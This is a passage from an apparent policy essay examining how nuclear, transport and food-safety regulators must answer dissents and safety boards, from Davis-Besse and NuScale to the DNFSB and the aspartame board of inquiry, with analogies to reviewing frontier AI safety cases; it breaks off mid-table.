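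The NRC staff reply to the committee's letters in writing. *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports* lists each letter with a second date, apparently the date of the reply. For five letters from March 2020, the two dates were between two and a little over five weeks apart. The exchange works much like a comply-or-explain rule, and it is more informative than an FDA advisory committee's vote because the committee identifies the doubt that the staff have to answer.

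The ACRS only advises, so the agency can approve a design that the committee has criticized. But the regulations require a committee report, so an applicant may be worse off if the committee will not finish its review than if it issues a critical report.

### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid, or head, of reactor vessels, and it wanted the plants most likely to have them to inspect by the end of December. One of these plants was Davis-Besse, in northwestern Ohio. According to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, every other plant like it had already found cracks. NRC staff prepared an order that would have required Davis-Besse to shut down by December 31. The owner, FirstEnergy, replied that the plant could safely operate until its planned refueling at the end of March. The NRC did not issue the order and instead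 accepted a shutdown date of February 16, 2002.

On March 7, 2002, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy discovered a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel of the reactor vessel head. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, published a report on the delay that December. According to the trade magazine ENR, the report concluded that staff had allowed the plant about six more weeks largely out of concern about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticized the report. In its formal response, the NRC (2003) defended considering cost as consistent with one of its performance goals, reducing unnecessary burdens on plant owners.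 It added that the deadline itself was meant to protect public health and safety.

The cavity does not prove that the NRC's decision was unreasonable given what it knew. The draft order was about cracked nozzles. A hole of that size had almost certainly been growing for much longer than six weeks, so the extension did not create it, but it let the reactor keep running with it. NIRS argues that the inspection vindicated the staff and senior managers whose safety concerns the agency had overruled. That seems right on the narrower question of whether the plant needed an early inspection.

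The case also shows how much the default changes once a plant has its license. An applicant has to resolve the regulator's doubts before it can operate, but here the regulator had to issue an order to stop a plant that was already running. The staff's doubts were of the same kind, but acting on them now had an immediate cost.

The formal channels described above would not fit such a case well. Under the current directives, an employee can refuse to concur in a document or challenge a position that the agency has signed. If the agency quietly drops an order, the employee has neither a document to refuse nor a signed position to challenge, unless an official also signs something that accepts the alternative.

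### Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's lead inspector for five years at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast, used both channels. In 2008 scientists discovered the Shoreline fault near the plant. In October 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, asked the NRC to approve how it was handling the new information about the fault. The Union of Concerned Scientists reported in *Diablo Canyon* that internal emails and memos showed the agency's reviewers had found the request unacceptable and planned to reject it.

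Peck argued that the company needed a license amendment to take account of the fault, and that the reactors should not run in the meantime. He began raising his concerns formally in 2012 and filed a differing professional opinion on July 19, 2013. The panel ruled against him. The Associated Press disclosed his confidential report in August 2014. *Regulators reject call for nuke plant shutdown* (Blood, 2014) reports that Mark Satorius, the Executive Director for Operations, rejected Peck's recommendation the following month, concluding that there was no immediate or significant safety concern.

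The agency's report rejected Peck's view partly on the grounds that there was more than one appropriate way to evaluate the new seismic information, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Can Take the Shakes, Say New Reports* (2014). Peck said that he had "apparently" misapplied the license requirements and the standards for judging whether equipment was fit to operate, but that he was still "not 100 percent convinced they got it right". Before the decision, the Union of Concerned Scientists had written that there was little doubt Peck was correct.

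Much of this disagreement was about what should happen before anyone knew whether an earthquake would damage the plant. Peck thought that a newly discovered hazard put the plant outside the terms of its license, and that it should stop operating until the license accounted for the hazard. The NRC thought that the plant could keep running as long as the agency saw no immediate danger. Because Peck was contesting the rule that the plant could run by default, an argument that it was probably safe did not fully address his objection.

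Peck was treated well by the standards of most dissent procedures. He got a panel and an answer from the top of the staff, and in *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, he wrote that the agency had "carefully considered" his recommendations and later published both his views and its own conclusions. But the process took nearly 14 months, and if Peck had been right, the plant would have run throughout on a license that did not cover the hazard. The 2023 directive sets goals of 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, or about ten months in total.

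### NuScale

NuScale Power asked the NRC to certify a design for a small reactor that would produce 50 megawatts per module. Certification approves a design without approving a specific site and lasts 15 years. A company that wants to build the reactor then applies for a combined license, which covers construction and operation.

The ACRS had doubts about NuScale's steam generators, in which water boils inside long helical tubes. Under some conditions, the flow in such tubes can surge back and forth, which engineers call density wave oscillation. NuScale calculated in a preliminary study that the resulting stresses would stay within the limits of the engineering code, but the committee was not satisfied and said so in a letter in March 2020. The NRC staff replied the next month, restating the committee's main conclusions that uncertainty about the oscillations meant the steam generators had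 "not yet been sufficiently validated" and that the tubes might wear faster than expected.

Nobody resolved this before certification. The staff proposed to leave the steam generator design out of what the certification would settle, so that the NRC could examine it again later. NuScale added a requirement that anyone applying for a license to build the plant must first develop a method for analyzing the instability (NuScale, 2020). It also proposed inspections and tests that the finished plant would have to pass.

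The committee treated another objection differently. NuScale's emergency cooling system boils and recondenses water, which could leave behind boron, the element that slows the chain reaction. The condensed water might then reach the core with too little boron. NuScale modified the design, but one ACRS member, Jose March-Leuba, complained that the fix relied on ten valves all working. In June, the ACRS wrote that it could not reach a final conclusion on safety until the issue was resolved, according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*. It finished its review in late July and advised the NRC to issue the final safety report (World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*).

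The design eventually received certification. The Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* listed the steam generators, a shielding wall, and possible leakage from a combustible gas monitoring system as still unresolved. The steam generator issue came up again in 2025, when NuScale sought approval for a version producing 77 megawatts per module. At a meeting that year, the ACRS again named the steam generator oscillations as an area of focus.

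Narrowing an approval in this way is honest as long as everyone can see what was left out. The dispute stayed on the record, and the people who had to deal with it knew they were responsible for it. Narrowing the approval also let NuScale get most of its design approved without waiting for an answer about one component. The drawback is that the first customer has to deal with the problem at a stage when changing the design may be expensive.

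The method requires another review before anyone can operate the reactor. A frontier AI developer that released a model and promised to settle an objection later would have no equivalent review, because releasing the model puts it into operation. A similar method might work for a staged release if the developer needed separate approval for each stage and the objection applied only to a later one.

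### After Executive Order 14300

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reform itself and speed up licensing. Congress had already pushed in this direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The order left the ACRS in place because the committee exists by statute, but cut its work to the statutory minimum. In *735th Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), the NRC announced that the committee's licensing reviews would focus on "truly novel and noteworthy" issues. The committee will do other work only if the commissioners direct it to.

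The committee is still active. In its agenda for May 2026, it set aside most of two days for draft rules on microreactors and other low-risk reactors and for changes under the order, and the agency was recruiting new members until the end of July. But the committee can no longer decide for itself to look into something outside its statutory duties. NuScale's steam generators would probably still have qualified as novel. It is less clear whether a familiar component with an unfamiliar fault, such as the reactor head at Davis-Besse, would have.

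NuScale wrote to the NRC in 2021 that the safeguards committee's review had been "unnecessarily broad and burdensome". It argued that a committee with limited resources and several advanced designs to review at once could delay plants that have better safety features than existing ones. This is a serious concern, because a delay may keep an older, less safe reactor or a coal plant running. But it is a stronger argument for giving the committee more staff than for letting others choose what it reviews.

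The dissent channels changed in March 2026. Mike King, the Executive Director for Operations, told Nuclear News that employees use them about ten times a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions, but that those cases can cause significant delays. Many of the issues, he said, "are not all that safety significant". The ADVANCE Act had directed the agency to keep the effect of a dissent on schedules in proportion to its importance for safety, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, had recommended much the same. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the new targets:

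| Type of case | Before, in business days | New target, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 (historical duration) | 11 to 15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 (goal, which the NRC did not always meet) | 11 to 21 |

To meet these targets, the agency now ranks each dissent by its importance for safety when it arrives and gives more resources to those that rank higher. It also checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish. King said these changes would not make the reviews less thorough.

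Some of these changes should help dissenters as well as applicants. Much of the old delay came from people fitting the work around their ordinary jobs, which helped neither group. Applicants want a quick answer to a non-concurrence because it holds up a document, while dissenters want a quick answer to a differing professional opinion because the disputed position stays in force until it is decided. Peck would have been better off with a rejection after one month than after 14, because he could have taken his case elsewhere sooner.

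The evidence for the new targets is thin, however. The NRC tried the process on two cases, both non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Nobody had yet tested whether a panel can investigate a differing professional opinion in 21 days, and the 2023 directive allowed 75 for the panel's report alone. That directive also warned against a "schedule-driven process" that fails to recognize the safety significance and complexity of an issue.

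The ranking is a bigger worry than the deadline, because the employee and the managers often disagree about how much an issue matters for safety. The agency saw no immediate danger at Diablo Canyon, and at Davis-Besse it allowed the inspection to be delayed. If the people ranking dissents share the managers' view, they may assign the quickest reviews to the dissents that most need careful ones. It would help if the submitter could contest the ranking, or if the agency published its rankings so that outsiders could later compare them with what happened.

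Employees still use the channels. In a recent paper on reactor inspections, the NRC staff recorded a non-concurrence about how inspectors decide which findings are more than minor. The commissioners approved the staff's proposal on March 25, 2026, according to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The dissent reached the final decision-makers but did not change the outcome, which is how the system is meant to work when they disagree with the dissenter.

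For some applications, the NRC must hold a hearing even if nobody opposes the license, which lets the commissioners or a licensing board question the staff's work. A final rule, NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), took effect on May 15 and gives the agency more freedom in how it conducts these hearings. A staff dissenter has no part in a hearing as such, but a less thorough hearing makes it less likely that somebody outside the staff will ask about the point in dispute.

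In a statement marking the order's first anniversary, the NRC (2026) described itself as "built for speed without sacrificing safety" and pointed to several licensing firsts. It is too early to check the safety claim, because design errors can take years to show up, and the agency now has fewer people to notice them. *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization*, in Nuclear News, reports a GAO finding that the NRC had a net loss of roughly 500 employees between July 2024 and June 2026. Some left for jobs in the nuclear industry, which is competing for the same specialists. A dissent panel needs members who understand the subject and had no part in the original decision, and a smaller agency will have a harder time finding them.

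## Independent safety boards whose recommendations must be answered

When the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards criticizes a reactor design, the NRC staff answer its letter in writing. Congress requires similar replies to two other boards. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) reviews the sites where the Department of Energy produces and maintains nuclear weapons, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents. Neither board can force anyone to adopt a recommendation, but a Cabinet secretary who receives one must either adopt it or explain why not.

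No outside body licenses the weapons sites, so they resemble frontier AI more closely than power plants do. Under the DNFSB's *Enabling Legislation* (2016), the Secretary of Energy both operates and regulates these sites. So the department decides whether a safety improvement is needed and would have to pay for it, much as an American AI developer does.

### Who must answer, and by when

The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the procedure in section 2286d of title 42:

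| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the Secretary a draft recommendation | Board | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Comment on the draft | Secretary | 30 days, or longer if the Board agrees |
| Publish the final recommendation and invite public comments | Board | "Promptly"; the public then has 30 days |
| Accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and publish the response | Secretary | 45 days after publication, plus up to 45 if the Board agrees |
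| Reaffirm or revise a recommendation that the Secretary has rejected | Board | No deadline |
| Make a final decision, publish the reasons and report to Congress | Secretary | 30 days after the Board's notice |
| Send the Board a plan for carrying out whatever the Secretary accepted | Secretary | 90 days after publishing the decision, plus up to 45 if the Secretary explains the delay to the Board and Congress |
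| Complete the plan | Secretary | One year, or report to Congress on the delay |

The Board can argue for a rejected recommendation a second time, but the Secretary makes the final decision. Unlike an ordinary exchange of letters, the procedure requires a Secretary who rejects a recommendation to reconsider it and defend the result in public. The report on the final decision goes to the congressional committees that fund and oversee the department, so a weak explanation could have consequences for the department. The Secretary must also report to the President and those committees if a recommendation turns out to be unaffordable or would interfere with the supply of nuclear weapons.

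When the Secretary initially rejects a recommendation and later accepts it, the fixed periods add up to 560 days, or 650 with the extensions for the response and the plan, not counting the time the Board spends deciding whether to reaffirm its recommendation. Nothing in the section stops the disputed activity in the meantime. Under a similar timetable, an AI developer could replace a model several times before it had to finish answering an objection to the first one.

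For an "imminent or severe threat" to public health and safety, a shorter process replaces the steps before the final decision. The Board sends its recommendation to the President and the Secretary of Energy, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy advises the President, who decides. The Board must publish the recommendation promptly, and the President must give Congress the decision and the reasons for it. This takes the decision away from the official whose facility is in question, which the FDA's procedures failed to do for Ellis Unger. But the President is that official's superior and may share the same priorities. Even for these threats, the law sets no fixed deadline and does not suspend work at the site.

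The publication duties do not cover classified information. The same problem would arise with AI, since publishing a detailed objection about biological weapons or hacking could be dangerous.

### A recommendation that the Secretary partly rejected

Operators of the department's nuclear facilities write documented safety analyses, which are much like safety cases. In August 2018 the department proposed changes to the regulation that governs these analyses, including dropping the requirement that it review and approve their annual updates. The Board thought the changes would weaken the department's safety rules, and it issued Recommendation 2020-1 on February 21, 2020. The Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021) describes what followed.

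The Secretary accepted part of the recommendation on June 11, 2020, but disagreed that the changes would weaken safety, maintaining that they would make the rules more effective and efficient. The department adopted the new regulation in October, while the dispute was still open. When the Board revised and reaffirmed its recommendation on June 1, 2021, it had to take account of a regulation already in force.

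On September 8, 2021, a new Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, accepted all 13 parts of the recommendation. She also wrote that the existing regulation, including the changes the Board had opposed, provided adequate protection. The details of her acceptance show how little the word can mean:

- The department accepted three parts that concerned changes to the regulation, but would not commit to making them. It argued that federal law on rulemaking did not allow it to promise an outcome in advance.
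- It agreed to an independent review of how its staff and contractors prepare and approve safety documents, while denying that ending the annual approvals had created a safety concern.
- The Board wanted a review of existing lower-hazard facilities to confirm that the department had put them in the right hazard category. The department replied that the Board had not supplied enough data to justify more reviews. It accepted this part anyway, and promised to look for the best way to write requirements that would give greater confidence in the categories.

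The first of these reservations is reasonable, because an agency that asks for public comments should not make its decision before reading them. The last reservation looks more like a polite refusal. Since the Secretary decides whether to call the response an acceptance, a count of accepted recommendations would record this one as a complete success for the Board.

The acceptance was also late. The law gives the Secretary 30 days after receiving the Board's notice to make a final decision, but this one came 99 days after the Board's letter. The Department of Energy (2022) sent its implementation plan on June 27, 2022, eight months after reporting the decision to Congress. Unless the Department published the decision very late, it missed the deadline for the plan, which runs from publication. The Board had waited more than two years for the plan.

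Still, in the second round the department committed to several reviews and to considering new requirements, which it had not done in 2020. It is hard to know whether the Board's persistence caused this, because a new administration had taken office in between. An objection that stays on the record can outlast the official who rejected it, but Unger's could not once the FDA had approved eteplirsen.

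The Board had used this power before, in April 2011, when it reaffirmed a recommendation about how the department's safety analyses should define adequate protection for workers and the public. The Department of Energy published the Secretary's decision and reasons two months later in *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010–1* (2011). The disagreement was more about acceptable risk than about evidence, so the published reasons are especially useful to Congress and the public.

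### From acceptance to action

Even full acceptance of a recommendation does not guarantee prompt action. In September 2014 the Board recommended better emergency preparedness at the weapons sites, partly because of how the department had handled a truck fire and a radioactive release at a waste repository in New Mexico. Jacobson and Fletcher (2014) reported in *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer* that the department accepted the recommendation within two months but said it could not finish carrying it out within the year the law allows.

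The department submitted its plan the following April. The trade publication ExchangeMonitor reported that some tasks could run until late 2017 and that the department would update the Board every six months. In February 2017 the Board's chairman asked for a long-overdue update, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Wants Update on DOE Emergency Preparedness at Nuke Sites* (2017). The law requires the Secretary to explain delays to Congress, but the Board cannot penalize anyone for them.

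The Board also raises many concerns in ordinary letters, which do not start the procedure in section 2286d. A 2024 letter concerned an underground laboratory in Nevada where scientists combine nuclear material with high explosives in experiments designed to avoid a chain reaction. People have known since at least 1989 that faults run through the tunnels, but nobody had evaluated whether the faults could rupture in an earthquake. Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026) quotes Austin Powers, an engineer at the Board, who worried that equipment might topple onto an experiment and set it off.

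The department replied in December 2024 that it was developing plans to investigate the faults. By April 2026, according to the Board, the department had taken no substantive action, although it was expanding the laboratory and expected to run more experiments. A formal recommendation would at least have required the Secretary to accept or reject it and to produce a plan for any part accepted. But issuing one became harder in January 2025, when the Board lost its quorum.

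These cases are too few to measure the Board's influence. The department might have made some of the changes anyway, and the threat of a recommendation may have prevented problems that the Board never had to write about. According to the DNFSB's website, the Board must also consider whether a recommendation is technically and economically feasible. This probably makes the department more likely to accept it, but it means that the Board has allowed for some of the department's practical difficulties before the department replies.

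### The National Transportation Safety Board

The duty to answer NTSB recommendations is simpler. Section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, requires the Secretary to answer each one in writing within 90 days. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations*, the Secretary must propose a timetable for anything the department will adopt and explain any refusal. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) adds a 30-day limit for recommendations the NTSB marks as urgent.

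The NTSB tracks the answers to its recommendations, although the law does not require it to reaffirm a recommendation or require the Secretary to decide a second time. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* explains that a new recommendation has the status "Open—Await Response" until the recipient has supplied enough information for the NTSB to judge whether the completed or planned actions are responsive, so a reply alone is not enough to close it.

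The NTSB's procedure has an advantage over the DNFSB's because the NTSB decides for itself whether a substitute for what it recommended is good enough. When the Department of Energy accepted a review of its facilities and then proposed something else, the report to Congress used the department's own word, "accepts." For a safety case, the equivalent of the NTSB's procedure would be a public list of objections in which the reviewer, not the developer, records which ones the developer has resolved.

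The Secretary must also send reports to Congress. The NTSB reviews each report and sends its comments to the Secretary and two congressional committees within 90 days, according to FindLaw's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*. The committees receive notice if the Secretary fails to submit a report.

Section 1135 requires only the Secretary of Transportation to reply to NTSB recommendations, but accidents often involve organizations outside the Secretary's department. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. The Secretary has to answer recommendations about the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, because it belongs to the Department of Transportation. The NTSB asks everyone who receives a recommendation to reply within 90 days, but section 1135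 does not require recipients outside the department, such as the Army, to do so.

A similar gap could easily arise with AI. Suppose a reviewer objects that criminals could misuse a model because of a weakness in how a cloud provider checks its customers. If the law required only the developer to answer, the provider would not have to respond, even though it is the one able to fix the problem.

The NTSB also has an advantage that an AI reviewer would usually lack. Most of its recommendations follow an accident, when the public is paying attention and nobody can argue that the danger is hypothetical. Someone who objects to a safety case before release is predicting an accident that may never happen, so a developer would find it much easier to publish a plausible reason for refusing the reviewer's recommendation.

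### When a board runs out of members

A duty to answer a safety board's recommendations only works if the board has enough members to issue them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Its chair, Joyce Connery, retired at the end of January 2025, leaving two members, and the DNFSB (2025) notified Congress that it no longer had a quorum. One of the two, Thomas Summers, reached the end of his second term that October.

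In 2019, Congress stopped members from staying past their terms in most cases, with an exception for preserving a quorum. The exception did not help Summers because there was no quorum left to preserve (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB Acting Chair Summers enters home stretch*). After he left, Patricia Lee was the only remaining member (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

The Board stood to lose mostly formal powers. The GAO (2025) warned that with one member the Board could lose its ability to issue recommendations or hold hearings. According to The Spokesman-Review, after a year without a quorum it would be able to offer little more than nonbinding advice. Its recommendations had never been binding, but the Secretary was obliged to reply to them, and that obligation would be lost. Board officials also told the GAO that the department might take their technical letters less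 seriously without a full board behind them.

The Board's staff kept working after it lost its quorum. In October 2025 the Board sent the department a report about the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, and its engineers were still describing the Nevada faults in public the following April. But without a quorum, the Board could no longer use the procedure that required the Secretary to answer their concerns.

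It could also interrupt a dispute. The Secretary has 30 days to make a final decision, starting when the Board gives notice that it has reaffirmed or revised a rejected recommendation. If the Board cannot act, it seems the 30 days never begin and the rejection stands.

DNFSB members retired or reached the end of their terms, and their seats stayed empty. A ban on firing members would not be enough to prevent this, because an administration that dislikes a board's advice can wait for members to leave, and the Senate can decline to confirm replacements.

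### Removing members, and what a new AI board could expect

President Trump has also directly dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions since the start of his second term, although federal statutes allowed their removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In May 2025 the White House fired Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chair. The Associated Press's *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026) reported that experts could not remember a similar firing from that board.

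In March 2026 it fired Todd Inman, a Republican who had worked in Trump's first administration and had been the NTSB's on-scene member after the Reagan National collision. Reuters' *Todd Inman* (2026) reports that he received no explanation, and that the Senate had recently confirmed John DeLeeuw, a safety manager at American Airlines, to Brown's seat. The NTSB's website then listed three members for the board's five seats.

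No evidence has emerged that either man lost his job over a safety recommendation. The White House attributed Brown's removal to his performance. But a member who can be dismissed without a reason cannot easily tell which findings might lead to dismissal, and may hesitate to publish those that would embarrass the administration.

Three months later, the legal protection largely disappeared. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices held that Congress could not limit the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission. They overruled a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on when it designed independent agencies. They argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the President. Otherwise, they reasoned, voters could not hold the President responsible for how officials apply the law.

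The three dissenters argued that the decision unsettled more than a century of law and that the founding-era evidence was more mixed than the majority allowed. The majority left some room for exceptions by not defining the limits of executive power and by noting that some bodies created by Congress might have none. On the same day, the Court upheld protections for governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's distinct history, which a new AI board would lack.

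The ruling's reasoning almost certainly covers the NRC's five commissioners, who license plants and issue binding rules. It is less clear whether it covers a board that mainly gives advice. District judge Dabney Friedrich faced that question in Brown's lawsuit and dismissed the case at the end of October 2026. Hoff (2026), in *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal*, reported that she relied on *Slaughter*. According to RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), she accepted that Trump had violated the statute but held that it could not override the Constitution. In her view, NTSB members perform executive functions when they investigate accidents, coordinate disaster responses, assist law enforcement and issue binding regulations.

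Other courts do not have to follow her, and the NTSB is an imperfect test of a purely advisory board because it issues regulations. But the decision weakens the case that a board can protect its members simply by having no power to enforce its recommendations. A board that only studied AI systems and informed Congress would have a better argument, because the Supreme Court distinguished the power to investigate and inform from the power to enforce the law. That argument would weaken as Congress gave the board more authority over private developers.

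Congress probably cannot create a federal AI board that can block deployments and whose members the President cannot fire. The Supreme Court's accountability argument is strongest for that kind of board, since stopping a company from selling its product is an exercise of government power. It is much less persuasive for a board that only asks questions and gives advice, because if the President can reject that advice and explain why, voters know who is responsible for the decision.

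Procedural rules may offer more protection than tenure. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules that Congress sets for agencies. It suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* with quorum requirements, which the NTSB already has, or by requiring more than a simple majority for a decision. Such rules make sense for an agency that can punish companies, because they prevent a few loyal appointees from using its powers alone. But if a board's main power is to demand an explanation, these rules could stop it from doing so when it loses members, as the DNFSB's experience suggests.

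An AI board could instead let its remaining members issue recommendations, however few remain, and let members serve until their successors arrive. Congress could also require developers directly to answer objections, and require every objection and reply to be published by a fixed date, so that no board vote was needed. A President could still replace the members with people who raised no objections, but it would be harder to suppress an objection already made.

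The technical staff who write the objections need protection too. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported that, the day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case from a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which left her firing in place. That board hears appeals from federal employees who lose their jobs, including reviewers who believe they were punished for dissenting. The Congressional Research Service says *Slaughter* may also affect the tenure of ordinary civil servants, a question the Court did not decide.

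## Scientific boards of inquiry and specialist tribunals as deciders

The safety boards described so far give advice that an official can reject. A government can instead give the decision to people outside the regulator's chain of command, who hear both sides and then rule. The FDA tried a version of this with aspartame, an artificial sweetener, and the United Kingdom does it routinely when companies challenge its regulators.

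### The objections to aspartame

In 1973 G.D. Searle asked the FDA to approve aspartame for use in food. The law required Searle to show a "reasonable certainty" that the sweetener was not harmful. The FDA approved it for dry foods in July 1974.

GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987) explains that anyone may object to a food additive's approval within 30 days and ask for a public hearing. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids damage animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, both did so. They feared that aspartame would cause brain damage in children.

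They could have insisted on a trial-like hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes within an agency. In November 1975 they agreed instead to a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three scientists from outside the FDA. Searle agreed to delay sales in the meantime.

The following month the FDA suspended the approval for a different reason. Its investigators had found serious problems in Searle's animal research, so the agency wanted to check that the data were reliable before any board interpreted them. FDA staff audited three studies, and a consortium of university pathologists, paid by Searle, audited another 12. The auditors found many small discrepancies, but in 1979 the FDA concluded that the studies were usable. Meanwhile, Olney had gone through the agency's files and found records of brain tumors in some rats fed aspartame. The Commissioner added the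 tumors to the Board's questions, although the FDA's Bureau of Foods, which had reviewed the sweetener, disagreed with Olney about them.

### How the Board worked

The FDA's rules for these boards are still in force, in Part 13 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* sets them out:

- The Commissioner can convene a board on any matter before the agency. Someone with a right to a formal hearing can also waive it and ask for a board, if the Commissioner agrees.
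- Members need relevant expertise and must be free of bias and conflicts of interest. Current FDA employees cannot serve unless every party agrees.
- The Commissioner picks one member from the names that the responsible FDA center and the company propose, and one from the other parties' names. The third member, who chairs the board, can come from anywhere.
- Before the hearing, each participant must hand over the relevant factual documents in its main files, including unfavorable ones.
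- Participants present their views in public without interruption, and the members question them. The rules of evidence do not apply.
- The board votes on a decision with detailed reasons, and any member may file a separate dissent.

For aspartame, the acting Commissioner chose one board member from each party's list. The Bureau had proposed Walle Nauta, a neuroanatomist, who became chairman. The objectors had proposed Peter Lampert, a pathologist, and Searle had proposed Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist. The board's decision would be binding unless the Commissioner overturned it, which made it much stronger than an advisory committee's vote.

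The Board heard three days of testimony in early 1980 and rejected the objection about brain damage in its October 1 ruling. According to FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), a 132-pound adult would have to drink about 24 liters of sweetened beverage in one sitting to reach even the cautious limit for pregnant women.

But the Board sided with Olney on tumors and revoked the approval until Searle had done more animal tests. UPI (1987) reported the vote as 3 to 0, so Searle's nominee voted against the company.

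### The tumor data and the override

One of the two main rat studies produced these results. The rates follow from the group sizes that GAO gives.

| Group | Rats | Brain tumors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aspartame | 120 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Lowest dose | 80 | 4 | 5.0% |
| Second dose | 80 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Third dose | 80 | 5 | 6.3% |
| Highest dose | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

The Board combined the two lower doses and the two higher ones, which gave tumor rates of 3.1% and 4.3%. This suggested that tumors increased with dose, as one would expect if aspartame caused them. The separate groups show no such trend. The Bureau objected that analysts should keep the groups the experiment was designed with, because the more ways they rearrange the data, the more likely they are to find a pattern by chance.

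In the other study, 3.5% of the rats that ate no aspartame had brain tumors. The Board thought this rate "bizarre" compared with published rates below 1%, and it discounted the study. The Bureau replied that the studies with low rates had flaws and that the National Cancer Institute had found tumors in 2.2% of untreated rats of the same strain from the same supplier.

The Board also mistakenly wrote that two treated rats had died with tumors at 8 and 16 weeks of age, and it took such early tumors as a warning sign. The rats had died at about 69 and 76 weeks.

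Arthur Hull Hayes, who had been Commissioner for less than three months, had to make the final decision. A panel of FDA scientists and a government lawyer advised him. Three of the five members who reviewed the tumor question thought Searle had not conclusively ruled tumors out. UPI reported that one of the panel's statisticians, Satya Dubey, had written in a memo that the data were too "worrisome" for him to recommend approval.

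The statisticians' best argument was about the size of the studies. They calculated that Searle's experiments had a 90% chance of detecting a 20% increase in the tumor rate, but only a 27.9% chance of detecting a 5% increase. Suppose that a harmless sweetener would pass such a test 95% of the time. One that caused the smaller increase would still pass 72.1% of the time. By Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of how well evidence discriminates, the result is

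$$\frac{0.95 - 0.721}{0.95 + 0.721} \approx 0.14$$

So passing the test was only weak evidence against an increase of that size. Other panel members answered that Searle had compensated for the small groups by feeding some rats 300 to 400 times the acceptable human intake.

On July 18, 1981, Hayes upheld the Board on brain damage, reversed it on tumors and approved aspartame. He published his reasons point by point, so outsiders can see where he differed from the Board. His arguments about the rats' ages and the combined groups were well supported. His citation of a Japanese study was harder to defend, because Searle had submitted it after the Board ruled and the other participants had not had a chance to critique it. A government lawyer on his panel said he could not use the study to support approval. Hayes maintained that he had enough evidence without it.

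Part of the dispute was about how much certainty to require, which correcting the Board's errors could not settle. Ten months earlier, the FDA had refused to approve another sweetener, cyclamate. In *Cyclamate (Cyclamic Acid, Calcium Cyclamate, and Sodium Cyclamate), Commissioner's Decision*, the Commissioner affirmed an administrative law judge's ruling because nobody had shown that cyclamate did not cause cancer. The objectors argued that aspartame's safety was similarly uncertain.

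When GAO interviewed the participants in 1986, Nauta accepted that the Board had been wrong about the rats' ages, and he saw no reason to withdraw the approval. But he still thought the Board had made the right decision, because a little more proof "would have been more comforting". Of the three doubters on Hayes's panel, two said they would have refused approval, and the third said he would probably have approved aspartame if he had been Commissioner.

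The Board was independent, but Hayes, who overturned its decision, headed the agency whose Bureau of Foods had argued for approval at the hearing. The rules did forbid private discussions of the case between the Bureau and Hayes or his panel, a safeguard Unger lacked when Woodcock judged his objection to eteplirsen. GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressed Hayes to approve the sweetener.

Senator Howard Metzenbaum had also asked about six former officials, including Hayes and the acting Commissioner who had chosen the Board. GAO's *Six Former HHS Employees' Involvement in Aspartame's Approval* (1986) found that five of the six had been involved in the approval and that four had been in contact with the manufacturer while in government. Regulators routinely talk to companies, so these contacts alone are weak evidence of improper influence.

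### Why the FDA hardly used boards again

Nearly seven years passed between the objections and the final decision:

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to use a board | August 1974 to November 1975 | 15 months |
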